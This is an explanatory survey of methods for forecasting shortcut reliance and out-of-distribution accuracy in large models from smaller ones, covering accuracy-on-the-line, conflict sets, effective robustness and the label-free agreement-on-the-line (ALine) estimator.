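# Predicting shortcut reliance in large models from families of smaller ones

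## What is being predicted, and from what

A *shortcut*, or *spurious feature*, is a cue that predicts the right answer in a model's training data but can fail elsewhere, and that the developers did not mean the model to learn. The *intended feature* is the property of the input that they wanted the model to use. Training a small model costs much less than training a large one, so researchers have tried to use trends across many small models to predict how a larger one will behave when the shortcut fails.

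The usual example of a shortcut is identifying cows by detecting grass, which works on most photographs of cows because they show grass. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed a commercial image tagger a cow in an alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. They then measured the effect with camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. Their classifier got 19.06% of images wrong at the locations where it had trained and 41.04% at new locations in the same region with the same species.

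Those two error rates correspond to *in-distribution (ID) accuracy* and *out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy*. ID accuracy is measured on new data drawn the same way as the training data, here new photographs from the old cameras. OOD accuracy is measured on data drawn differently, here photographs from new cameras.

High ID accuracy cannot rule out a shortcut, because the shortcut also works on ID data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy task in which a small network learned to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training images was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network did very well on new images built the same way, but fell to random guessing when the shapes were moved to other corners, because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules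 fitted the training images (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since moons were smaller), and the data gave no reason to prefer one over another. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) makes the same point about bird photographs. If species and background always coincide, the labels give no basis for choosing between them.

Shortcuts also occur in text. When asked whether one sentence contradicts another, language models tend to answer "contradiction" whenever a word such as "never" or "no" appears, according to a review by Du, He and colleagues (2022), *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*.

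To find out which cue a model uses, a researcher needs a *conflict set*, which is a set of test cases where the shortcut and the intended feature indicate different answers. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes one for pairs of similar animals, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken. In training, each animal appears against only one background, for example snow for one and grass for the other. The test photographs include each animal against the other's background. *Shortcut reliance* is the share of conflict-set cases in which the model gives the answer the shortcut indicates.

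### Why anyone wants a forecast

Developers can measure shortcut reliance directly in a finished model, but by then they have already paid to train it. At the largest scale they can train a model only once, as König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) note in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, so they experiment on smaller models first. If they could predict from those smaller models which cues the large one would rely on, they could rebalance its training data or redesign its training environments before the run began.

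The smaller models used for prediction usually come from a *scaling family*, a set of models that share a training recipe but differ in size, data or compute. Each training run also has a *seed*, a number that determines its random starting weights and the order of its data. Two runs that differ only in seed can produce models that behave differently, so a single small model is one sample from a distribution of possible outcomes.

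König and colleagues state plainly that experiments on small models, however many or careful, cannot establish that their results carry over to a large one, so someone has to check at the larger scale. A practical way to do this is a *back-test*, which fits the trend on the smaller models of a family and compares its forecast with larger models left out of the fit. Even a good back-test covers only sizes that already exist, and a behaviour that first appears above those sizes would leave no trace in the models tested.

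### Forecasting from accuracy and forecasting from size

One kind of forecast predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. The procedure in *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) is to train many models on the same data, varying the architecture, the amount of data, the seed and so on, and to test each on an ID set and an OOD set. Each model is then plotted as a point, with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other, to see whether the points form a line.

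Both axes use the *probit scale*. Accuracy stops at 100%, so a straight line through raw percentages will sooner or later run off the chart. The probit transform passes accuracy through the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, written Φ⁻¹, and this stretches the range near 0% and 100%. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes about 3. Going from 84.1% to 97.7% thus counts as the same distance as going from 97.7% to 99.9%, which fits the experience that the last few points are the hardest to win. The fitted line is

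Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = *a* · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + *b*

and *accuracy on the line* is the name for the finding that, for many models and many kinds of shift, the points do fall close to such a line.

The line also serves as a baseline. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two models, one with 80% ID and 75% OOD accuracy and the other with 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first. To separate robustness from plain accuracy, the paper defines *effective robustness* as a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy, so a model on the line scores zero.

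Fitting the line normally takes labelled OOD data, which can be expensive. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) instead uses *agreement*, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, which can be computed without labels. For neural networks, when accuracy follows a line, OOD agreement plotted against ID agreement follows nearly the same line. The paper calls this *agreement on the line* and uses it to estimate *a* and *b* without OOD labels.

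Neither version can yet forecast the OOD accuracy of an untrained model, because the line converts ID accuracy into OOD accuracy and an untrained model has no ID accuracy. Someone must first estimate it from size or compute, and the slope *a* multiplies any error in that estimate. How serious this is depends on the quantity being estimated. Developers can extrapolate pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, across large increases in compute. König and colleagues cite a 67-billion-parameter model whose performance its makers predicted from runs with a thousandth of the compute. They report a more mixed record for benchmark scores.

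The other kind of forecast plots reliance directly against size or compute, without using ID accuracy. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It studies a cue in the prompt, which is not quite a shortcut in the training data, but the method carries over. Language models completed "The capital of Germany is" after a misleading prefix, and the paper measured how much the prefix raised the model's raw score for the misleading word. It fitted a power law, *E(N) = a · N^b*, across seven Cerebras-GPT models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, where *N* is the number of parameters and *E* is the size of the increase. When the prefix was a false statement, such as that the capital is Munich, the exponent *b* was −0.33, and the increase fell from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest. When the prefix was a stray word such as "Calculator",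 *b* was +0.22, and the increase rose from 0.82 to 1.97.

So the same seven models became harder to mislead in one way and easier in another. This fits poorly with the review by Du and colleagues, which concluded from comparisons of base and large versions of the same language models that smaller models are more prone to pick up spurious patterns. That may be true on average, but it doesn't determine whether larger models will rely more or less on a particular cue. When performance gets worse as models grow, it is called *inverse scaling*.

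Forecasting from size requires a conflict set, which someone can build only if they already suspect the shortcut. A plot of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy can use any shifted test set, even one whose difficulties nobody has diagnosed, but it is then unclear what the OOD accuracy measures.

### Why OOD accuracy is not shortcut reliance

A model can fail on unfamiliar data for reasons other than a shortcut, and the animal photographs again show how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of failure. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP, a widely used family of models that match images to captions. One CLIP model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but 70.91% of those on grass. The researchers collected 45 animal classes with similar gaps into a benchmark called CounterAnimal and attributed these gaps to reliance on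 the background.

The background explains only part of the gap between common and uncommon settings. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut out the animals and put them on plain grey, which shrank the gap from 15.0 points to 8.5. More than half of the gap therefore remained with no background to rely on, presumably because the photographs in uncommon settings are harder in other ways. With a variant of CLIP that is also given the animal's outline as a hint, the gap shrank only from 17.0 points to 15.2, but this is weaker evidence because the variant still receives the background pixels.

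Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, studied the same benchmark by masking groups of patches to locate the image regions behind each of a CLIP model's predictions. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but they could attribute only 6.23% and 7.26% of those errors to the background. Most of the rest were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar taken for a cheetah. Their method attributes each prediction to either the foreground or the background, so it may miss cases where both contributed. They also found correct answers that relied on the shortcut, such as a water ouzel recognised by the water around it, and these still count towards accuracy.

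A conflict set with many possible answers makes it possible to measure accuracy and the rate of shortcut answers separately. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew handwritten digits in textures and fitted simple classifiers on top of existing image models. When texture matched the digit no more often than chance during fitting, the classifiers were right on 58.9% of conflict cases and gave the texture's answer on 5.1%. The other 36% of answers matched neither the digit nor the texture. When texture matched the digit every time during fitting, ID accuracy rose from 61.7% to 98.7%, conflict accuracy fell to 0.5% and texture answers rose to 97.5%.

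When there are only two possible answers, errors caused by the shortcut can't be separated from other errors, because every mistake on a conflict case, where the cue is present but the label contradicts it, is also the shortcut's answer. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, therefore compares how often the classifier gives the shortcut's answer on conflict cases with how often it gives that answer when the cue is absent. It counts only the excess as evidence of reliance.

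Some studies instead report a ratio, the share of answers matching one cue among all answers that match either. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that is right about shape 8% of the time and texture 2% of the time gets the same ratio as a model at 80% and 20%. A trend in the ratio across model sizes could therefore come from a change in accuracy on either cue, or from accuracy on both falling at different rates.

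### A worked example with three models

A small invented example shows how far apart accuracy and reliance can drift. Suppose a task has many possible answers. The shortcut is right in 95% of ID cases and always wrong on the conflict set. A model follows the shortcut with probability *r*. Otherwise it uses the intended feature, which gives it the right answer with probability *c* in both settings, and when that fails its wrong answer is never the shortcut's. Its shortcut reliance is then exactly *r*, and

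ID accuracy = 0.95*r* + (1 − *r*)*c*

conflict-set accuracy = (1 − *r*)*c*

| Model | *r* | *c* | ID accuracy | Conflict-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 0.70 | 82.5% | 35% |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.80 | 92% | 16% |
| Large | 0.2 | 0.97 | 96.6% | 77.6% |

Suppose we had only the small and medium models. On the probit scale, their ID accuracies are 0.935 and 1.405, and their conflict-set accuracies are −0.385 and −0.994. The line through these two points has a slope of about −1.29. Suppose we also had a perfect estimate of the large model's ID accuracy, which is 96.6%, or 1.825 in probit units. The line would then predict a conflict-set accuracy of about 6% (−1.54 in probit units), but the true figure is 77.6%.

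Extrapolating reliance from model size would do no better here. Reliance rises from 50% in the small model to 80% in the medium one, so any simple trend would predict a further rise, but the large model's reliance is 20%. Accuracy on the conflict set falls and then rises, a pattern called U-shaped scaling, and two points from the falling part don't show that a rise will follow.

ID accuracy rose throughout, and rewriting its formula as *c* + *r*(0.95 − *c*) shows how it could. Following the shortcut more often raises ID accuracy while *c* is below 0.95 and lowers it once *c* passes 0.95. The small and medium models are below that threshold and the large model is above it. A researcher who tracked *c* separately, for instance on test images with the shortcut removed, would at least see it approaching the threshold. Above the threshold, however, the incentive to follow the shortcut less often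 is weak. A large model with the same *c* of 0.97 that still followed the shortcut 80% of the time would score 95.4% ID, barely a point below the one in the table, and 19.4% on the conflict set.

A milder test set would hide most of this. If the shortcut still worked in 70% of OOD cases, the three models would score 70%, 72% and 91.6%. OOD accuracy would then rise slightly from the small model to the medium one, while reliance rose from 50% to 80%.

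## Surveys of trained image classifiers: accuracy on the line

Researchers first saw the line clearly while checking whether reported gains in image classification were real or the models had merely adapted to particular test images. By 2019 they had been tuning classifiers against the same two test sets for almost ten years: CIFAR-10, with small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, with photographs in a thousand. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets from the same sources and with the same labelling instructions, using 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

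Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. In raw percentages, the points lay close to these two lines:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 · old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 · old accuracy − 20.2

The slopes are above 1, so later models gained more accuracy on the new images than on the old ones. They should have gained less if years of tuning had only fitted the old test images. AlexNet, an early neural network, scored 56.5% on the old ImageNet images and 44.0% on the new ones, a drop of 12.5 points. The best model scored 82.9% on the old images and 72.2% on the new ones, a drop of 10.7 points.

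Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fitted the models' accuracies better on a probit scale than as raw percentages. On ImageNet, the probit line held for models with accuracies from 21% to 83%.

Small choices in building a test set also shift the line. The researchers recorded the share of paid workers who picked each candidate photograph as an example of its class, then used these shares to build three correctly labeled ImageNet test sets from one pool. On the set that best matched the original test set's shares, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. It was 3.2 points lower on a set of photographs that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points higher on the most-picked photographs. Each set gave a good straight line, but the lines were in different places, so forecasting accuracy on a particular test set requires a line fitted on that set.

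### Why a line might appear

Recht and colleagues offered a small mathematical model of how such a line could arise, and warned against taking it for the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill *s*, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(*s* − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², averaging over the images gives

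accuracy = Φ( (*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

On the probit scale, accuracy is therefore a linear function of *s*. A second test set with its own μ and σ gives another linear function of the same *s*. Eliminating *s* leaves a straight line between the two accuracies, with

slope = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)

intercept = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

Suppose the two sets have the same spread and the second is harder by half a probit unit. A classifier with 84.1% accuracy on the first set then gets 69.1% on the second, a loss of 15 points. One with 97.7% gets 93.3%, a loss of 4.4 points. The second classifier loses less because it was more accurate to begin with, without any special resistance to the shift.

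The derivation works because a single number, skill, determines a classifier's accuracy on both sets. Shortcut reliance would be a second number, and two classifiers with the same ID accuracy could differ in it. We would expect a tight line if the classifiers differ mainly in skill, but also if their shortcut reliance happens to rise or fall with skill. The plot alone isn't enough to determine which is the case.

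### What lifts a model off the line

Taori and colleagues used 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions to look for models with higher OOD accuracy than the line predicts. They fitted the line only to the 78 models trained on ImageNet without any particular effort to make them robust. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNetV2, a rebuilt ImageNet test set, with an *r*² of 1.00 (*r*² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for). *r*² was 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows objects in a wide variety of scenes, and 0.83 for one set of video frames.

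Another 86 models used a technique meant to make them robust, but most of these techniques gave little or no effective robustness on these test sets. The main exceptions were models trained on far more data, and their gains were small and uneven. Several models trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, but one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.23. Robustness to one kind of shift also did not carry over well to another. Among specially trained models, effective robustness to artificial corruptions such as blur and noise had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

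ImageNet-A, one of the test sets in the study, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50, a standard network of moderate size, had misclassified. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet scored close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Among the high-accuracy models, each further point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. A forecaster who had fitted a line to the weaker models alone would have predicted almost no progress. The bend in the trend comes from selecting images that one model got wrong, and a conflict set built the same way could produce a similar bend.

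*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses "effective robustness" in a different sense, to mean OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, and notes the conflict with the earlier definition. By this measure, AlexNet scores 78% on the rebuilt ImageNet and the best model in Recht and colleagues' survey scores 87%, although both lie close to the same line. A ratio that rises with model size therefore does not show that the larger models have left the trend.

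### Size, training time and data

Miller and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale, with more than 3,000 independently trained models and about 100,000 evaluations, many of them of checkpoints saved partway through training. The models ranged from modern neural networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests, and on many shifts the old and the new methods shared a line. Some of their fits on the probit scale were:

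| Training data | What changes in the OOD test | Models | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.1) | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures taken from ImageNet (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set (ImageNetV2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, satellite images | Later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered objects | New surface textures | 39 | 0.975 |
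| iWildCam, camera traps, after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The loosest fit in the table is for camera traps, where Beery and colleagues had found large drops in accuracy at new locations. Some of that looseness is measurement error, because Miller and colleagues scored models on iWildCam by averaging over species, and many species have ten or fewer test photographs.

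The most important result for extrapolation in "Accuracy on the Line" is that changing one thing at a time moved models along the line but left the line where it was. The paper tested a linear classifier, a method based on random image features, and a family of ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a second rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2. It varied the depth of the ResNets from 18 to 101 layers and the number of random features from 1 to 16,384, along with learning rates and other settings. It also tested ResNets after each of 350 passes through the training data, and trained models on as few as 1,000 of the 50,000 training images. The *R*² was 0.99 in every case. The paper found the same pattern on the satellite images, on artificial fog and on CINIC-10.

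If this held generally, a developer could fit the line using small, briefly trained models, then predict a large model's OOD accuracy from an estimate of its ID accuracy. But going from 18 to 101 layers is a modest step compared with the range in Kukreja and colleagues' study, where the seven Cerebras-GPT language models span more than a factor of 100 in parameters. *R*² also describes how well the line fits the models already in the plot, and Miller and colleagues did not set the strongest models aside and try to forecast their accuracy.

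Their most accurate CIFAR-10 models suggest how such a forecast might go wrong. Two that were also trained on a large pool of unlabelled pictures fell below the line on CIFAR-10.2 and above it on CIFAR-10.1. The researchers could not tell whether the extra pictures caused this or the trend bends at very high accuracy. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the lines fitted to ordinary neural networks predicted the accuracy of the weakest models poorly.

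An *R*² can also be near 1 despite errors that matter, because when accuracies range from 20% to 95%, an error of several percentage points barely lowers it. Miller and colleagues therefore stated a stricter conjecture that, for shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, every model trained by minimising its average error on the training set has an OOD accuracy within one percentage point of the curve. They presented their experiments as evidence for this, not proof.

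### Where the line breaks

The survey's clearest failure was on Camelyon17, a set of small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes. The task is to detect whether a patch contains tumour tissue. The training patches come from three hospitals and the OOD patches from another. Among models with about 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95%. The *R*² was 0.40, so a developer who knew only a model's ID accuracy could have predicted very little about its accuracy at the new hospital.

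Miller and colleagues tested several explanations. Random variation between training runs was not a sufficient explanation, since averaging each model over ten seeds left the *R*² at 0.39. With ImageNet pretraining, the *R*² was lower, at 0.05. Stopping each run when its accuracy on ID validation data peaked, and then averaging over seeds, raised the *R*² to 0.77.

Hospitals stain their slides differently, so the researchers also randomly altered the colours of the training patches to imitate those differences. This raised average OOD accuracy and brought the *R*² to 0.77, or 0.95 after averaging over seeds. The improvement suggests that the original models had relied on staining colour to very different degrees despite scoring alike on familiar hospitals, as would happen with a shortcut. This is unconfirmed, because the researchers did not build a conflict set to measure that reliance. All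 the models trained with altered colours had high ID accuracy, so the results do not cover weaker ones.

The test set may be part of the problem, because its 85,054 patches come from only ten slides, and patches from the same slide look alike. Miller and colleagues simulated this with pictures of aeroplanes and cats by making a full-sized test set from altered copies of a few originals. The linear fit was very poor with only one or two originals per class and much better with 100 or more.

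*Accuracy on the Line* also found that the line could fail under simple image noise. When isotropic Gaussian noise, which varies independently and by the same amount at every pixel, was added to CIFAR-10 pictures, the *R*² was 0.44. When the noise had the same covariance as the pictures, so that neighbouring pixels tended to vary together, the *R*² was 0.93. The paper's theorem about linear classifiers had suggested that covariance would matter. Both corruptions look like noise to the eye, so how severe or natural a shift looks is a poor guide to whether the line will hold.

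The choice of ID test set can also disrupt the linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. An earlier version of iWildCam split each camera's photographs at random between training and ID testing. Camera traps shoot in bursts, so some ID test photographs were near-copies of training photographs. Fine-tuned models clustered at high ID scores while their OOD scores varied widely, which made the plot almost vertical. The later version splits the photographs by date, and the relationship is much clearer. Such leakage is a risk for models trained on huge collections of web data, because it is hard to know what the training data contains.

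### Pretrained models

Most large models are now pretrained on broad data, so it matters whether pretraining shifts the line. Miller and colleagues found that this depends on the task. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images did better on both axes but fell on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On iWildCam, a set of camera-trap photos, the fine-tuned networks followed a different line, and changing the weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights, moved them off it. The researchers guess that ImageNet teaches a network to cope with viewpoints missing from the camera-trap data, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly overhead.

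Models used *zero-shot*, with no training on the task's own data, lay above the usual line on CIFAR-10, closer to equal accuracy on the original and rebuilt test sets. The researchers tested ImageNet classifiers on both sets, restricting their answers to classes that match CIFAR-10's. Since these classifiers had never seen CIFAR-10's training pictures, nothing in their training favoured its original test set, so part of the usual drop probably comes from patterns learned in CIFAR-10 training. They still did somewhat worse on the rebuilt set, so part of the drop probably comes from harder images. CLIP, the family of image-and-caption models that Wang and colleagues tested on animals, also lay slightly above the line when used zero-shot.

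A forecaster would therefore need small models that share the large model's pretraining data and adaptation method. Small models trained from scratch could lie very close to a straight line, and the large model could still lie far from it.

### What a tight line leaves open

The surveys show that, for many shifts, models produced by a wide range of common methods fall on one curve. This pattern is not mathematically necessary. Miller and colleagues point out that anyone can build an exception by making a good classifier guess at random some of the time. If a ten-class model with 95% ID and 85% OOD accuracy guesses on half the images, it scores 52.5% and 47.5%, which puts it above the usual curve. No one would want such a model, but it shows that the pattern is a property of the models people have trained so far. The existing plot is not enough to determine in advance whether models from a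 new training recipe will share it.

A good fit also doesn't show that the shift tested any shortcut. A shortcut that works in CIFAR-10, such as detecting sky to recognise planes, presumably works in the rebuilt CIFAR-10.1 too, so a model that uses it could sit exactly on the line and still fail on a plane in a hangar. A line fitted on a mild shift is therefore weak evidence about a shift that reverses a cue. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested models on several kinds of shift, with datasets of equal size, and found that broken spurious correlations were significantly harder than the other kinds, even when several of the others occurred together.

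### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys cover newer networks, and their results are less tidy, partly because the old test sets are outdated. *LAION-C* (2025) notes that the traditional ImageNet shift tests have become less challenging for models trained on web-scale data. Such a model may well have seen sketches, cartoons and fog in training, in which case a high score on them is weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar data.

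Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) report the largest apparent counterexample in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They tested 3,000 vision transformers on eight shifted versions of ImageNet and concluded that ID accuracy might not be a very good indicator of OOD accuracy. But they drew 1,000 designs from each of three large parent networks, and within each group ID accuracy spanned only 0.56 to 2.25 points. When ID accuracy varies this little, even a strong linear trend helps little in ranking the models by OOD accuracy. The designs also inherited their weights from the parent network, whereas Miller and colleagues trained their models independently.

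On ImageNet-D, a set of generated pictures with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, OOD accuracy in the three groups still spanned 8 to 10 points. With about 4,800 pictures in the set, chance could explain some of that spread but probably not all of it. Parameter count also predicted OOD accuracy only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.36. The width of the network's internal representation generally mattered more than any other design choice, and depth mattered only slightly, so two models of the same size could differ in OOD accuracy because one was wide and the other deep.

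*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) varied the severity of the shift instead. It tested more than 40 classifiers on generated ImageNet-style pictures with 14 kinds of change, such as snow or a painted style, each at five strengths. Larger models generally lost less accuracy, which the researchers attribute partly to their higher ID accuracy, consistent with the line. In one family of five transformers, however, the average loss relative to AlexNet's rose at two of the four steps up in size (0.747, 0.758, 0.610, 0.574 and 0.582, from smallest to largest). Rankings also changed with severity. One transformer did better than its rivals on lightly painted pictures but worse on heavily painted ones. A forecast made at one severity may therefore fail at another, even for the same kind of shift.

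For models that take both images and text, *OODBench* (2026) reports large drops in accuracy without fitting a line. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 86.7% on the ID items, 74.9% on one OOD set and 58.9% on a harder one, where guessing would get about 50%. Google's Gemini got 77.3% on the first OOD set and 57.0% on the harder one. When prompted to reason step by step, it got 68.6% and 68.9%. Its weights hadn't changed, so each point on the plot for these models represents a model prompted in a particular way. The small models and the large one would need the same prompting for their trend to be informative.

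A second property may help predict performance under shift where accuracy does not. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) scored how well the intermediate steps of eight models matched what the images showed. In a group of models with accuracies between 67.8% and 73.2%, this score differed by up to 10.8 points. Among pairs of models within one point of each other in accuracy, the one with the better score lost 4 to 7% less performance under the shift. After controlling for accuracy, the score had a correlation of 0.68 with the share of performance retained. The 24 data points come from eight models on three benchmarks, so they are not independent, and a few unusual models could account for much of the correlation.

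## Surveys without labels: agreement on the line

Fitting the lines in those surveys required labelled OOD data. Agreement is the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, so it can be measured without labels. Baek and colleagues measured it for 50 ImageNet networks and for the neural networks in Miller and colleagues' collection, with at least 150 networks for most shifts. They plotted pairs of networks as points, with ID agreement on one axis and OOD agreement on the other, both on the probit scale.

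Where the accuracy points lay close to a line, with an *R*² of at least 0.95, the agreement points did too, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept. Where accuracy followed a line only loosely, with an *R*² of 0.75 or less, so did agreement. The researchers chose these thresholds for convenience, and in their wider results the two lines came closer together gradually as *R*² rose.

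| Shift | Accuracy line: slope, intercept | *R*² | Agreement line: slope, intercept | *R*² | Average error of the estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.999 | 0.857, −0.205 | 0.997 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.996 | 3.93 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972, −0.274 | 0.993 | 2.06 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial fog | 0.834, −0.228 | 0.995 | 0.870, −0.239 | 0.996 | 1.45 |
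| FMoW, satellite images | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.995 | 1.30 |
| iWildCam, camera traps | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.424 | 4.95 |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.226 | 5.47 |

The last column gives the error of the better of two estimation methods, both described below. To test whether the slopes matched, Baek and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of ten models for each shift with a tight line and compared the two slopes in each group. The difference was statistically significant only on CIFAR-10.2. The test did not cover intercepts, which differ by 0.042 on FMoW.

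### Why the match is surprising

Agreement doesn't by definition imply accuracy, since two models can agree on every input and be wrong every time. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) gave an earlier hint that the two are connected. It reported that the rate at which two runs of one recipe disagree comes close to their test error. The match was closer when the runs had different training data. On CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in a hundred classes, such runs had a test error of 68.2% and disagreed on 69.8% of pictures. Runs that shared their training data and differed only in their starting weights had almost the same test error, 68.1%, but disagreed on only 59.5%. Estimating their accuracy from their agreement would have overestimated it by almost 9 points.

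Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showed that the equality follows almost immediately if the runs are jointly *calibrated*, meaning that an answer given by 70% of the runs is right 70% of the time. Checking calibration on new data takes labels, which the method is meant to avoid. For 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, they found that calibration was worse on pictures from another source. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of many OOD predictors, found that agreement still ranked performance well on a set of cell images where calibration was poor.

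Agreement on the line does not require agreement to equal accuracy. If both lines hold with the same slope *a* and intercept *b*, subtracting one from the other gives, in probit units,

(average accuracy − agreement) OOD = *a* · (average accuracy − agreement) ID

Two networks may therefore agree more often than they are right, as long as the excess on OOD data is *a* times the excess on ID data. Baek and colleagues found this relationship even for pairs with different architectures, pairs of inaccurate networks, and pairs of checkpoints from one training run, but they have no explanation for it.

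The accuracy and agreement lines matched only for neural networks. On CIFAR-10 with artificial fog, the researchers also tested logistic regression, nearest neighbours, random forests and other older methods. Their accuracies lay on the same line as the networks', but their agreement lines had different slopes and intercepts.

### From agreement to an accuracy estimate

Baek and colleagues turned the finding into an algorithm called ALine. The simpler version, ALine-S, has four steps:

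1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled ID data.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair of models, once on ID inputs and once on unlabelled OOD inputs.
3. Convert the agreement rates to probit units and fit a straight line by least squares, which gives *a* and *b*.
4. Convert each model's ID accuracy to probit units, multiply by *a*, add *b*, and convert the result back to a percentage.

A satellite-image model with 60% ID accuracy is at 0.253 in probit units. The FMoW agreement line gives 0.954 · 0.253 − 0.121 = 0.121, or about 55% OOD accuracy. The line fitted with labels gives 0.952 · 0.253 − 0.163 = 0.078, or about 53%. Almost all of the difference comes from the intercepts. For a model with 90% ID accuracy, the two lines give OOD accuracies of 86.5% and 85.5%.

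ALine-S uses a model's OOD answers only to help fit the line. The other version, ALine-D, also uses them to adjust that model's own estimate. For any two models, the accuracy line implies that

average OOD accuracy = *a* · average ID accuracy + *b*

with everything in probit units. If the agreement line has the same slope and intercept, *b* equals the pair's OOD agreement minus *a* times its ID agreement. Substituting this for *b* gives

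average OOD accuracy = OOD agreement + *a* · (average ID accuracy − ID agreement)

Every term on the right side of the equation can be measured without OOD labels. Each pair of models gives one equation, so *n* models give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 equations for *n* unknown OOD accuracies. A unique solution requires at least three models, and with more than three, the algorithm finds the best fit by least squares.

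Suppose two satellite-image models each have 60% ID accuracy and agree on 65% of ID images. The FMoW line predicts they will agree on about 60% of OOD images. If they agree on only 57%, the equation gives an average OOD accuracy of about 52%, whereas ALine-S would still give 55%.

Baek and colleagues report an average error of 2 percentage points or less where agreement is on the line. Most of their results fit this, but on CIFAR-10.2 the error was 3.93 points with both versions of the method. The agreement and accuracy lines there were both almost perfectly straight but had different slopes. For a network with 95% ID accuracy, the agreement line gives 87.6% and the accuracy line gives 83.6%.

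Fewer than 15 models were enough for good estimates on the three shifts where the researchers varied the number. They also tried checkpoints from a single training run, and the average error was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2.

ALine-D needs the large model's own answers, so before training the model, a developer could use only ALine-S, with a forecast of the model's ID accuracy.

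### Fine-tuned foundation models

Baek and colleagues' networks had mostly trained from scratch for many passes through the data, so two runs could end up quite different. Developers now more often start from one *foundation model*, a large model pretrained on broad data, and fine-tune it briefly. Two such runs may keep most of the same errors. OOD accuracy is usually lower than ID accuracy, so for the accuracy and agreement lines to match, the models must also agree less often on OOD data. Near-copies of one model might agree just as often.

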